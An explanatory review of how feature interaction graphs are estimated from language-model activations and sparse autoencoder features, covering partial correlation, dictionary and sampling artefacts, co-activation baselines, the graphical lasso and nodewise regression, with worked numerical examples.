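# Estimating feature interaction graphs from neural network activations and checking them without a known answer

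## What a feature interaction graph is and why its true form is unknown

A feature interaction graph shows which internal units of a neural network depend on each other. Each node is one unit, and an edge joins two nodes when their outputs still vary together after accounting for all the other nodes. Researchers estimate these graphs from recorded activations. Biologists estimate similar graphs for genes, and neuroscientists for brain regions. In all three fields, the correct graph is usually unknown, so researchers can't check their estimates against it.

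A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer contains many simple computing units called neurons, and a neuron's activation is the number it outputs at a given token. Neurons are hard to interpret as nodes of a graph, although they are the obvious choice. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025), a description of methods from the AI company Anthropic, notes that neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to several unrelated concepts. A likely reason is superposition, in which a network that has more concepts to represent than neurons spreads each concept over many neurons. An edge between two polysemantic neurons could therefore come from an interaction between any concept in the first and any concept in the second.

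Much recent work therefore uses features as nodes. A feature is a learned direction or unit that researchers hope stands for one concept, and the usual tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network that learns from the activations of the first. At each token it takes the activation vector h and computes

z = σ(W h + b), then ĥ = V z + c.

The vector z has one entry per feature. The function σ sets most entries to zero and keeps the rest positive. Each column of V is one feature's direction in activation space, so ĥ is a reconstruction of h from a few directions in a large dictionary. Training minimizes the error ‖h − ĥ‖² while either penalizing the use of many features or capping the number used. *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) mainly uses a dictionary of 16,384 features for one layer of GPT-2, a small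 language model from 2019, with at most 64 features active at any token.

Running a corpus through the network and recording the activations gives a data matrix with n rows, one per sample (such as a token), and p columns, one per unit. Estimation starts from this matrix, whether the units are raw neurons or SAE features. With 16,384 columns, about 134 million pairs of units could have an edge between them.

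### Correlation and direct dependence

The simplest graph joins two units whenever their columns correlate. The standard objection is that correlated units may not influence each other directly. For example, two genes with no direct influence on each other can show highly correlated expression because a third gene regulates both (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025, *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs*).

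A correlation graph can connect units that interact only indirectly. Suppose unit 1 has variance 1, unit 2 is 0.6 times unit 1 plus independent noise, and unit 3 is 0.6 times unit 2 plus independent noise. The noise has variance 0.64, so every unit has variance 1. Neighbouring units then correlate at 0.6, and units 1 and 3 correlate at 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, although they are linked only through unit 2. The correlation graph therefore has a third edge, between units 1 and 3. More data will not remove this edge, because the correlation is real. Raising the cut-off is not a general solution either, because with links of 0.9 the indirect correlation would be 0.81, which is stronger than many direct links elsewhere.

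Partial correlation is the correlation between two variables after removing the linear effect of all the others. To get it for units 1 and 3, we first predict each from unit 2. The best linear prediction is 0.6 times unit 2 in both cases. We then subtract the predictions and correlate the remainders. The covariance of the remainders is 0.36 − 0.36 − 0.36 + 0.36 = 0, so the partial correlation of units 1 and 3 is zero.

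With thousands of units nobody wants to run separate regressions for every pair, and there is a shortcut. The precision matrix Θ is the inverse of the covariance matrix Σ, and it contains all the partial correlations at once. For the chain:

```
covariance Σ               precision Θ
1.00   0.60   0.36          1.5625   -0.9375    0
0.60   1.00   0.60         -0.9375    2.1250   -0.9375
0.36   0.60   1.00          0        -0.9375    1.5625
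```

The partial correlation of units i and j is −θij / √(θii θjj), where θij is the entry of Θ in row i and column j. Because of the minus sign, a negative off-diagonal entry in Θ means a positive partial correlation. For adjacent units the formula gives 0.9375 / √(1.5625 × 2.125), about 0.51, and for the end units it gives zero. The graph has an edge for each nonzero entry above the diagonal, so here the edges are 1–2 and 2–3, which form the chain. Real data never produce exact zeros, and when units outnumber samples the sample covariance matrix has no inverse, so estimators such as the graphical lasso and nodewise regression add a penalty that pushes weak links to zero.

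A missing edge between two variables is supposed to mean that they are conditionally independent. *Bayesian Structure Learning in Undirected Gaussian Graphical Models* (2023), a review of the statistics, defines Xi and Xj as conditionally independent when P(Xi | Xj, rest) = P(Xi | rest). This means that once the values of all the other variables are given, learning Xj doesn't change the distribution of Xi. *Structure Learning in Graphical Modeling* (2016) uses the name conditional independence graph for the smallest graph in which every absent edge corresponds to such a statement. A graph with every edge present therefore implies no conditional independence.

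Mateos and colleagues explain that, for jointly Gaussian data, a partial correlation of zero is equivalent to conditional independence. In general, it rules out only linear dependence that remains after accounting for the other variables. SAE features are not Gaussian, since they are mostly zero and never negative. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) argues that a Gaussian graphical model fitted to them gives inconsistent estimates of the conditional independence structure. A precision matrix of SAE features is still a well-defined summary of linear dependence, but a zero entry does not establish that two features are conditionally independent.

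### Three things that people call interaction

An edge in such a graph describes a relationship between columns in a table of activations. People also use "interaction" for a connection through the weights and for the effect of changing one unit on another. Neuroscience has a separate name for each of these, as *Comparison of derivative-based and correlation-based methods to estimate effective connectivity* (Laasch, Braun and colleagues, 2025) sets out. Functional connectivity is statistical dependence between recorded activities, structural connectivity is the anatomical wiring, and effective connectivity is how activity in one node mechanistically affects activity in another. An interaction graph corresponds to functional connectivity, which, as *Analysing connectivity with Granger causality and dynamic causal modelling* stresses, implies nothing about how the dependence arose.

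*Circuit Tracing* has working examples of the other two kinds of evidence, weights and perturbations. Its features come from a transcoder, a relative of the SAE that imitates a layer's computation, whereas an SAE only rebuilds the layer's activations. Ameisen and colleagues compute a "virtual weight" between two features by adding up the linear paths from the earlier feature's output to the later feature's input. On a particular prompt, the strength of the edge is that weight multiplied by the earlier feature's activation. They then perturb features inside the model and check whether other features move as the edges predict. They need the perturbations because their replacement network could reproduce the model's outputs by a different mechanism.

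The chain shows how much these meanings can differ. If the influence instead ran from unit 3 through unit 2 to unit 1, or if unit 2 drove both of its neighbours, the same coefficients would give the same correlations (0.6, 0.6 and 0.36) and the same precision matrix. Yet directly changing unit 1 would change unit 3 only in the original arrangement. Passive data of this kind therefore cannot distinguish the three arrangements, however much is collected.

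An edge can also appear between units that have no connection and no correlation. Suppose units 1 and 3 are independent and both feed unit 2 with coefficient 0.6, again with all variances at 1. Their correlation is zero, but their partial correlation given unit 2 is about −0.56, because if unit 2 is high and unit 1 is low, unit 3 was probably high. Accounting for the other units, which removed a misleading edge in the chain, creates one here. Features of a single layer have no weights between them, so an edge between two of them cannot be a direct influence in either direction.

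Weights mislead in the opposite way, because a virtual weight may be large between two features that never matter on the same text. Ameisen and colleagues found that weights taken across all prompts were often harder to interpret than graphs for single prompts, which they attributed to interference between features.

### What people want the graph for

One attraction of the statistical graph is that it needs only recorded activations, with no intervention on the network. It also addresses a gap in how features are studied, which is usually one at a time even though they do not behave independently. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom describe features for "some of" and "all of" that fire together in varying proportions. The mixture tracks a scale of phrases from "many of" to "almost all of", which is missed when either feature is studied alone.

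One use of the graph is to look for modules, which are groups of units with many edges inside the group and few leading out. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* frames the similar problem of finding which features jointly cover one multi-dimensional concept as estimating a graphical model. Another use is to find features that are split or duplicated versions of each other. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* proposes its graphs as a way to study splitting and merging. Plain pairwise relations work poorly for this. *When Trees Are Not Enough* (2026) lists co-activation, redundancy and overlap in composition among the sources of spurious links in graphs built from such relations.

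The graph could also supply candidates for circuit analysis, which tries to work out which features jointly produce a behaviour. Testing every pair by intervention is impractical when there are tens of thousands of features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) therefore uses sparse linear regression to propose circuits. If somebody tests the candidates, a false edge among them wastes one experiment, which is less serious than a false claim about the model in a published map of how it organises its concepts.

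### Known weights, no reference graph

Neuroscientists without a wiring diagram at least know that the wiring exists. For the worm *C. elegans*, anatomists have traced all of it, so anyone can check an estimate from recorded activity against their diagram. An artificial network's weights are all available, but they don't directly give a feature interaction graph, because they connect neurons and the graph's nodes are features. The weights are also partly arbitrary. Bushnaq, Mendel and colleagues (2024) point out in *Using Degeneracy in the Loss Landscape for Mechanistic Interpretability* that many parameter settings implement the same function. For example, in an attention head, the part of a language model that moves information between tokens, the output and value matrices affect the result only through their product, so any number of different matrix pairs give the same head.

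The features come out of a training run, and a second run gives somewhat different ones. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 SAEs on the same GPT-2 activations, changing only the random seed. They counted a feature as recurring when another run contained a direction with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 to it. Many features recurred in nearly every run, and a smaller group in almost none. The unstable features contributed little to the reconstruction, and as a group they filled much the same subspace each time. The runs differed mainly in how they divided that subspace into individual features. This still matters for a graph, because its nodes are the individual features.

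Researchers also have to choose how many features an SAE's dictionary contains. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, concluded that SAEs do not find a set of units that is unique, complete and atomic (not divisible into smaller units). In an earlier case they cite, one feature for base64 text, a way of writing data as characters, became three in a larger dictionary: one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded ASCII. A larger dictionary can also combine features. A small dictionary might describe coloured shapes with three colour features and three shape features, while a larger one has nine features for the combinations, such as "blue square". "Blue" and "square" are then separate nodes in the small dictionary's graph and may share an edge, but the larger dictionary represents them as a single node, so there is no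 edge between them to estimate. Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise choosing it to suit the task.

The choice also affects edges that seem unrelated to it. If unit 2 in the earlier chain is replaced with two near-copies, each equal to unit 2 plus its own independent noise of variance 0.1, unit 1 has a partial correlation of about 0.15 with either copy, down from 0.51 with unit 2, because each copy already accounts for most of what unit 1 shares with the other. The edge between the two copies is about 0.82. If the dictionary instead misses unit 2, an edge of 0.36 appears between units 1 and 3. The underlying process is the same in all three cases, but a sparse estimator with a cut-off between 0.15 and 0.36 would draw a different graph for each.

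Dependence between features also reflects the corpus as much as the network. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses features that co-occur unusually often to find odd correlations in collections of text. In a dataset called Tulu, it found a correlation between mathematics and hope. This correlation comes from the text rather than from how language models compute, so the edge may well disappear if other text is run through the same model and SAE. *Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* accordingly calls its graphs "dataset-conditioned".

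A true graph exists only relative to a fixed network, dictionary, corpus and rule for sampling tokens. Together these determine a definite set of conditional dependences, and more tokens bring an estimate closer to it. But more tokens cannot turn the estimate into the graph of the network, because a different dictionary or corpus would have given a different, equally valid target. Some theorists have also stopped assuming that there is a true set of features to recover. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* instead examines what any optimal dictionary must look like, because simple models of how the data arose fit language-model representations poorly.

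Laasch and colleagues face the milder version of the problem, in which wiring exists but nobody has traced it. They argue that a single estimated matrix has little value on its own because nothing can fundamentally validate it. They propose putting the estimated connections into a simulation and checking whether it reproduces the recorded activity. They count a match as a strong sign that the connections are right, provided that the assumed behaviour of each node is also valid. They also concede that recreating a system's activity this way generally has no unique solution.

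## Choosing the units, the samples and a simple baseline

Estimating a graph requires choosing the columns and rows of the data matrix, and either choice can add or remove edges. Even seemingly routine choices, such as dropping features that rarely fire, can change the graph a lot.

### Which units become nodes

One advantage of neurons over SAE features is that they are part of the network itself, so they don't depend on a second training run. But neurons are so often polysemantic that researchers usually use features and accept the side effects of the dictionary.

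A single layer is the simplest case. Graphs that span several layers often take their features from the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads and adds its output to. Anything a layer does not change carries over to the next, so SAEs trained separately on neighbouring layers often learn the same feature again. In *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024) followed a feature for panic through the early layers of GPT-2. Its correlation with its counterpart one layer up was always 0.96 or more. An edge between two such features is real, but it mostly reflects copying. Copies also distort a graph of partial correlations, because each weakens the other's links, as the two near-copies of unit 2 did earlier. The number of pairs also grows quickly. With 24,576 features in each of 12 layers, there are about 6.6 billion pairs between adjacent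 layers alone.

A dead feature, one that never fires on the corpus, has zero variance, so its correlation with any other feature is undefined and it has to be removed. A feature that fires on every token also has zero variance once the activations are reduced to on and off, and in raw counts it co-occurs with every feature that fires. Problems with rare features are harder to spot because their correlations look normal. Two features that each fire on three tokens out of ten million, and share two of them, correlate at 0.67. To guard against this, Balcells and colleagues counted a pair as never firing together if it did so ten times or fewer. Between layers 4 and 5, at least 96% of pairs fell in that group with 2 million tokens, and 86% still did with 10 million.

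Winnicki, Gnanasekaran and Darve (2026) used stricter filters in *Domain-Filtered Knowledge Graphs from Sparse Autoencoder Features* to build a graph of the biology concepts in one textbook. They first removed features with a firing rate below 0.05% or very little total activation, then the weakest fifth of each layer. They ranked the rest by how much more each one fired on the biology book than on history and geology textbooks, and by how concentrated its firing was in particular parts of the book. An automated reviewer then checked the top 30,000 for a visible biology concept. This filtering removes features for punctuation and formatting, which would otherwise link to nearly everything. The drawback for a conditional graph is that two biology features that fire together because of a discarded feature gain an edge, as units 1 and 3 did when the dictionary missed unit 2.

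### What counts as one sample

A row of the matrix can be a single token, a block of text or an average over a document, and this choice can greatly change the correlations. Suppose half the documents in a corpus are code, and two features each fire on 10% of the tokens in code, independently of each other, and never elsewhere. Their correlation across single tokens is about 0.05. If we average each feature over 256 tokens per document and correlate the averages, we get 0.93, because averaging removes most of the token-level variation and leaves the difference between code and other text. Both correlations are correct, but only the second would produce an edge in most graphs, and that edge would reflect the type of document.

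Marking a feature as present when it fires anywhere in a block has a similar effect. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, did this with blocks of 256 tokens to find features that fire in the same document as well as those that fire on the same token. A feature that fires independently on 1% of tokens appears in 92% of such blocks. Two unrelated features of this kind have a Jaccard overlap (samples where both fire, divided by samples where at least one does) of 0.005 over tokens and 0.86 over blocks. Real firings cluster, so the overlap rises less in practice, but it still rises. Winnicki and colleagues start from sentences and mark a feature as present in a paragraph or chapter if it is present in any sentence there, so the same effect occurs in their larger units.

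Tokens have a different problem. The tokens of one document share a topic and often whole phrases, and the model computes each activation partly from the tokens before it. A standard formula from survey statistics gives a sense of the loss. If each document has m tokens and two tokens of the same document correlate at ρ, then n tokens tell us as much about an average as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent ones. For an edge, the quantity being averaged is the product of the two centred activations, so ρ refers to that product. With 10,000 documents of 1,000 tokens and ρ = 0.05, ten million tokens are worth about 196,000. The estimated correlation isn't biased by this, but anyone who treats the tokens as independent will report error bars about seven times too narrow. Li and colleagues limited the problem by taking at most four blocks from each of 50,000 documents. When splitting the data, whole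 documents should stay on one side.

Balcells and colleagues compared correlations from 10 million tokens with those from 100 million and found a mean absolute difference of 0.00019. This is only limited evidence that 10 million tokens are enough, because most of the entries are close to zero in both cases. The mean is taken over billions of entries, so it would barely change if the correlations for the few thousand strongest edges had shifted.

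### What the dictionary adds of its own

Many SAEs keep a fixed number of features at each token. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, for example, train dictionaries of 16,384 features and keep the 64 largest. Write aᵢ = 1 if feature i fires and 0 if it doesn't. If exactly k features fire every time, the sum of all the aᵢ is always k, and nothing can covary with a constant. So for every feature i,

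var(aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ cov(aᵢ, aⱼ) = 0.

Every row of the covariance matrix therefore sums to zero, and a matrix like that has no inverse, however many samples there are. With three features of which exactly one fires, each equally often:

```
covariance
 2/9   -1/9   -1/9
-1/9    2/9   -1/9
-1/9   -1/9    2/9
```

Each pair correlates at −0.5, although the features are unrelated except that only one can be active at a time. With p features and every set of k equally likely to be active, the correlation is −1/(p − 1), which is too small to notice at p = 16,384. But the precision matrix still doesn't exist, because each indicator equals k minus the sum of the others.

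Dropping one feature restores the inverse but makes things worse. In the symmetric case, every remaining pair has a partial correlation of exactly −0.5, because once we know all the other features, the pair and the dropped feature share a fixed number of remaining places, as in the three-feature example. Dropping dead features changes nothing, because they never contributed to the sum. Dropping many live features does help. If m of the p features remain, the partial correlation is −1/(p − m + 1), so removing half of a large dictionary makes it negligible.

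The exact constraint doesn't hold for some SAEs. Koromilas and colleagues set negative values to zero before picking the top 64, so a token with fewer than 64 positive candidates has fewer than 64 active features. The strengths of the active features don't sum to a constant either, so a covariance matrix of raw activations need not be singular. One feature can still displace another from the top 64.

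An SAE trained with a penalty on total activation has no fixed k, but it also restricts which features can coexist. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* derives the restriction for an idealised version of this problem from the condition that no small change to the solution lowers the training loss. For two features, the restriction uses feature 2's rescaled activation, which is its activation minus the mean activation, divided by that mean. This is −1 when feature 2 is off and positive when it fires more strongly than average. At an optimum, the negative of the cosine between the two features' directions must lie within the range of feature 2's rescaled activations on samples where feature 1 is off. The same must hold with the features swapped.

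Sparse, independent features pass at any angle because each covers its full range while the other is off. Mutually exclusive features also pass at any angle if each is off at least half the time. Two features that are never off together fail if their directions are closely aligned. A hierarchy fails almost completely. Suppose "labrador" fires only when "dog" does. On the samples where "dog" is off, the range shrinks to the single value −1, which requires a cosine of 1, so the two features would have to be identical. An optimal dictionary therefore replaces the hierarchy with exclusive features. It can split "dog" into breeds, or keep a "dog" feature that no longer fires on labradors (absorption).

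This is a problem for an interaction graph because a concept and its special case are about as closely related as two features can be. Suppose 1% of tokens concern dogs and a fifth of those concern labradors. If both features fired wherever they should, their on/off correlation would be 0.45. After absorption, the dog feature no longer fires on labrador tokens, so the two never fire together and their correlation is about −0.004. The edge disappears because of how the SAE divides the activations, regardless of how the network processes dogs.

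The same theory also predicts misleading negative edges. A one-dimensional quantity that is active on more than half the samples gets two features that point in opposite directions, and SAEs for Google's Gemma 2 models contain such pairs. The graph then shows a negative edge between two halves of one variable. If the dictionary has enough features, one optimal solution assigns each data point one feature of its own. No two features would then fire together, so a co-activation graph would have no edges.

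*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* also tested the condition on a real SAE for GPT-2, trained on English web text. Among about 14 million pairs of reasonably active features, there were no violations on the training corpus or English Wikipedia, but there were some on French and German Wikipedia and on code. For example, a feature that marks French loan words in English text fires widely on French Wikipedia, including every time a feature for "as" or "like" fires. These two features are nested on French Wikipedia but not on the English text, which is direct evidence that the edges depend partly on the corpus. However, the condition is necessary but not sufficient, and its derivation covers penalised dictionaries rather than those with a fixed k.

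*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes two ways a dictionary can represent a concept that varies continuously, such as temperature or the day of the week. It can use a small group of features that all fire together, or features that each cover a separate stretch of the concept and exclude each other. In the paper's synthetic tests, changing only the number of active features moved the SAE from one kind of solution to another. The same concept's features would therefore have positive edges in one graph and negative edges in the other. Some strongly dependent pairs of features may also never become two separate nodes. The training algorithm proposed in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) is expected to recover every feature only if features co-occur less than a critical rate.

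### A co-activation graph as the baseline

A co-activation graph takes little more than counting. For each pair of features, count the samples where both fire, turn the count into a score and keep the pairs with high scores. The choice of score matters, as three made-up pairs over 10,000 tokens show:

| Pair | Both fire | Jaccard | Overlap | Phi |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unrelated, each on 5,000 tokens | 2,500 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0 |
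| Related and rare, each on 20 tokens | 15 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| 50 tokens, all within another's 1,000 | 50 | 0.05 | 1.00 | 0.21 |

The overlap coefficient divides the joint count by the count of the rarer feature, and phi is the ordinary correlation of the two on/off columns. Raw counts rank the unrelated pair highest. Jaccard discounts common features but still gives the unrelated pair 0.33 and barely detects the nested pair. Only phi is zero for the unrelated pair, although it can't get near 1 when one feature is much more common than the other. Counting all tokens where the two features agree, whether on or off, is worse than any of these for sparse data, because two rare features that are never on together are still both off on nearly every token.

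Studies also define firing differently. Li and colleagues counted a feature as firing when its activation was above 1. Balcells and colleagues set the threshold at 20% of the feature's own maximum, because maxima differ so much that no single threshold suits all features. A plain correlation of the raw activations doesn't need a threshold.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) scores pairs of features by mutual information, which measures how much knowing whether one feature fired reduces uncertainty about whether the other did. It divides this by the geometric mean of the two features' entropies, keeps the top 1% of pairs and runs Leiden, an algorithm that splits a graph into densely linked groups. Dropping groups of fewer than four features left 814 clusters. Mutual information has no sign, so two features that never fire together can score as high as two that always do. Keeping the top 1%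 fixes the edge density in advance, so pure noise would yield just as many edges.

Phi or the plain correlation over single tokens is a sensible default baseline. Comparisons with a more elaborate graph should use the same nodes, documents and edge density. If the densities differ, the results may differ only because one graph has more edges.

Balcells and colleagues built the best-known early graph across layers. They computed correlation, Jaccard and two directional scores for every pair of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2. Sufficiency is how often the later feature fires when the earlier one does, and necessity is how often the earlier feature fires when the later one does. At a correlation cut-off of 0.95, more than half the features in a layer had no counterpart in the adjacent layer, rising to 80% in later layers. The cut-off came from a person judging whether pairs of feature descriptions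 meant the same thing, so these shares are rough. Some patterns in the graph resembled logic gates. A layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 features did, one for the Baltic region and one for names connected with Estonia, which Balcells and colleagues read as an AND gate. High necessity shows that both earlier features usually fire when the later one does, but an AND gate also requires the later feature to fire whenever both earlier ones do, which necessity doesn't measure.

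Li and colleagues grouped the roughly 16,000 features in one layer of Gemma-2-2b by co-occurrence within blocks of 256 tokens. A group for code and mathematics appeared under all five scores they tried. This agreement strengthens the result, but with blocks that long, the group could come almost entirely from the corpus, which contains both code documents and ordinary prose.

The biology graph of Winnicki and colleagues raises a similar doubt. Chapters on inheritance, biotechnology and the endocrine system occupied distinct regions of the graph, and four subchapters on the respiratory system overlapped within one region but peaked in different places. Winnicki and colleagues drew the graph without using the chapter labels, but the labels did affect which features became nodes, because the filter favoured features concentrated in particular sections, as they acknowledge. The graph's recovery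 of the chapters is therefore partly a result of this selection, and a graph of the book's words might well recover them too.

### Decoder directions and learned products

Another graph takes little compute and needs no text. It scores the similarity of two SAE features by the cosine between their directions in activation space. Li and colleagues found that features with similar directions also tend to fire together, more clearly in layer 12 than in layer 0, and that phi matched the geometry best of their five scores. Balcells and colleagues tried comparing directions across layers early on, but found the results unpromising and dropped the approach. One reason they give is that the model may organise its residual stream differently from layer to layer. A more basic concern is that, according to the dictionary theory, independent sparse features are stable at any angle, so a high cosine doesn't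 imply that two features depend on each other.

*PolySAE* measures something different again. An ordinary SAE adds up the directions of its active features, so "star" and "coffee" contribute the same two directions whether the text is about Starbucks or just happens to involve both. Koromilas and colleagues add a term for each pair,

zᵢ zⱼ bᵢⱼ,

where bᵢⱼ is a direction that contributes only when both features are active. (There is a similar term for triples.) To avoid learning a separate direction for each of 134 million pairs, they build all the bᵢⱼ from a small set of shared components, typically 64. The length of bᵢⱼ, suitably scaled, is the learned interaction strength.

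In GPT-2 this strength barely correlated with how often two features co-occurred (r = 0.06), whereas the covariance of ordinary SAE features followed co-occurrence closely (r = 0.82). A covariance graph therefore mostly shows which features often occur together. The learned products reflect something else, but the low correlation isn't evidence of real composition, because weights that were pure noise would also have a correlation near zero with co-occurrence. Koromilas and colleagues had a language model rate 70,000 of the stronger pairs, and 12% scored above 0.9 for matching the combined concept. They also steered GPT-2 towards 27 such concepts and got better results than an ordinary SAE on 21. But the steering added the two features' individual directions and left out the product term, so it supports PolySAE's features more than its interaction strengths.

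Each co-activation score compares only two columns at a time, so none of them can separate a direct link from an indirect one. This is the same problem as in the three-unit chain, and it is common because features are often copied between layers. Suppose features A and B in one layer correlate at 0.6, and feature D in the next layer is nearly a copy of A and correlates with it at 0.95. B then correlates with D at 0.57 even if it contributes nothing to D. Balcells and colleagues discarded only similarities below 0.1, which would keep both the A-D and B-D edges. When they switched off earlier features, correlation only weakly predicted the effect.

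## Estimating direct links with the graphical lasso and nodewise regression

Two penalised estimators are standard for finding direct links. The graphical lasso fits the whole precision matrix at once. Nodewise regression predicts each unit from all the others and turns the selected predictors into edges.

### The graphical lasso

The input is the sample covariance matrix S, usually after scaling every column to variance 1 so that the penalty has the same effect on every unit. The estimate is the positive definite matrix Θ that minimises

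−log det Θ + tr(SΘ) + λ Σᵢ≠ⱼ |θᵢⱼ|.

The first two terms measure how badly Θ fits the data. For Gaussian data they are the negative log-likelihood, up to constants. With a single unit of variance s they reduce to −log θ + sθ, which is smallest at θ = 1/s. With many units and no penalty, the minimum is at S⁻¹, if that inverse exists. The log term grows without limit as Θ approaches a matrix that has no inverse, so the estimate is always invertible. The third term penalizes every link. Its slope stays at λ all the way to zero, so weak links end up at exactly zero. A squared penalty would only shrink them, because it flattens out near zero.

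The fitted graph implies a covariance matrix, W = Θ⁻¹. At the minimum, W matches the sample variance of every unit. If an edge has a positive partial correlation, wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ − λ, and if it has a negative one, wᵢⱼ = sᵢⱼ + λ. For a missing edge, wᵢⱼ lies within λ of sᵢⱼ. So a pair needs no edge if the rest of the graph reproduces its covariance to within λ.

Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, made the method practical with an algorithm that solved 1,000-unit problems in about a minute. It updates W one column at a time, which is called block coordinate descent:

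1. Start with W equal to S, but multiply the off-diagonal entries by 1 − λ.
2. Pick a unit j. Let W₁₁ be W without row and column j, and let s₁₂ be column j of S without its diagonal entry. Find the coefficients b that minimise ½ bᵀW₁₁b − bᵀs₁₂ + λ Σ|bₖ|.
3. Replace the off-diagonal part of row and column j of W with W₁₁b.
4. Move to the next unit, and keep cycling until W stops changing.
5. Read off the precision matrix. Its diagonal entry for unit j is θⱼⱼ = 1 / (wⱼⱼ − bᵀW₁₁b), and the rest of column j is −θⱼⱼb.

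(Friedman and colleagues also penalise the diagonal, so their version starts from S + λI.) Step 2 is a lasso, a regression with a penalty on the absolute size of its coefficients. The algorithm solves it by cycling through the coefficients. For each one, it takes the covariance that the other coefficients leave unexplained, moves it towards zero by λ, stopping at zero, and divides the result by the variance of that coefficient's predictor.

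Mazumder and Hastie (2011), in *The Graphical Lasso*, showed that the graphical lasso algorithm optimises over W, so the objective for Θ can get worse between steps. They also found that the algorithm occasionally fails to converge when it starts from the solution for another penalty, and that the final Θ is sometimes not the inverse of the final W. A quick check is to multiply the two matrices, which should give the identity.

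### The chain at two penalties

In the three-unit chain from earlier, neighbours correlate at 0.6 and the end units at 0.36. With unlimited data, S would equal the true covariance matrix.

With λ = 0.3, W starts at 0.42 for neighbours and 0.252 for the ends. Begin with unit 3. Its coefficient on unit 2 is 0.6 − 0.3 = 0.3. That leaves a covariance of 0.36 − 0.42 × 0.3 = 0.234 with unit 1, which is below λ, so unit 1 gets a coefficient of zero. The new column of W has 0.126 for unit 1 and 0.3 for unit 2. The same steps for unit 1 give 0.3 for unit 2 and 0.09 for unit 3. Unit 2 then gets a coefficient of 0.275 on each end, its column comes out at 0.3 in both places, and further passes change nothing. Converting to partial correlations gives the last column of this table:

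| Partial correlation | True | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Units 1–2 and 2–3 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.29 |
| Units 1–3 | 0 | 0.013 | 0 |

The larger penalty finds the chain but almost halves the strength of its links, while the smaller one adds a false edge even though the data are perfect. At λ = 0.1, neighbours have a fitted covariance of 0.5, so the chain alone gives the end units a covariance of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. This is 0.11 below the observed 0.36, which is a larger gap than λ allows, so the graphical lasso adds an edge between the end units.

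If neighbours correlate at ρ, the false edge appears whenever λ is below 2ρ − 1. At ρ = 0.9, only penalties between 0.8 and 0.9 give the right graph, and at 0.9 the true edges disappear as well. It is often better to keep λ small and then delete weak edges, as Wang and Allen (2021) propose in *Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables*. With ρ = 0.9 and λ = 0.1, the true edges come out at 0.55 and the false one at 0.19, so any cut-off between these values recovers the chain, although on real activations nobody knows where that gap is.

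### Nodewise regression

The other estimator comes from Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*. For each unit j it finds the coefficients that minimise

(1/2n) ‖xⱼ − Σₖ≠ⱼ bₖxₖ‖² + λ Σₖ≠ⱼ |bₖ|,

where xⱼ is the column of activations for unit j. (Meinshausen and Bühlmann leave out the ½, so their λ is twice as large for the same fit.) The units with nonzero coefficients are j's estimated neighbours. This works because the best unpenalised coefficient on unit k is −θⱼₖ/θⱼⱼ, which is zero exactly when the precision matrix has a zero there.

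The regression for one unit may select a second unit even when the regression for the second does not select the first. The AND rule draws an edge only if both regressions select the other unit, while the OR rule requires only one to do so. Suppose unit A correlates at 0.8 with B and at 0.3 with C, and B and C are linked only through A. At λ = 0.2, the regression for C selects A. The regression for A selects B, and the remaining covariance between A and C is then too small for C to be selected. The edge between A and C is real, but only the OR rule keeps it. A common feature with many neighbours could lose many edges this way under the AND rule.

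In the chain, nodewise regression gives the right graph under both rules at both penalties. At λ = 0.1, the regression for unit 1 has a coefficient of 0.5 on unit 2, which leaves 0.36 − 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06 for unit 3, below λ. The corresponding value in the graphical lasso was 0.11 because it used the shrunken covariance of 0.5 between units 2 and 3, where nodewise regression uses the observed 0.6. Friedman and colleagues pointed out that this is the only difference between the two methods' column problems. In their timings, the graphical lasso was about three times slower than nodewise regression, but it produces a proper precision matrix, which the separate regressions may not.

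Nodewise regression can work well with few samples. Meinshausen and Bühlmann simulated 1,000 Gaussian units joined by 1,747 edges. From 600 samples, either rule found 1,109 of those edges and added only two false ones. This was an easy test, though, because no unit had more than four neighbours and all the links had similar strength.

### When the estimators find the right edges

*High-dimensional covariance estimation by minimizing ℓ1-penalized log-determinant divergence* (Ravikumar, Wainwright and colleagues, 2008) gives conditions under which the graphical lasso recovers the exact graph with high probability. The number of independent samples has to grow like d² log p, where p is the number of units and d is the largest number of neighbours any unit has. Nodewise regression requires d log p. Ravikumar and colleagues suspected that the graphical lasso's extra factor of d might come from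 their proof rather than from the method.

The number of samples required grows slowly with dictionary size, since going from 768 units to 131,072 raises log p only from 6.6 to 11.8. A few highly connected features matter much more, because going from 10 neighbours to 100 multiplies d² by 100. The formula is useful for this kind of comparison but not for deciding how many tokens to collect. With the constants from the proof, it gives more than ten million times d² log p samples, while 600 were enough in the simulation. The logarithmic growth also assumes activations without heavy tails, and features that are mostly zero fit that assumption poorly.

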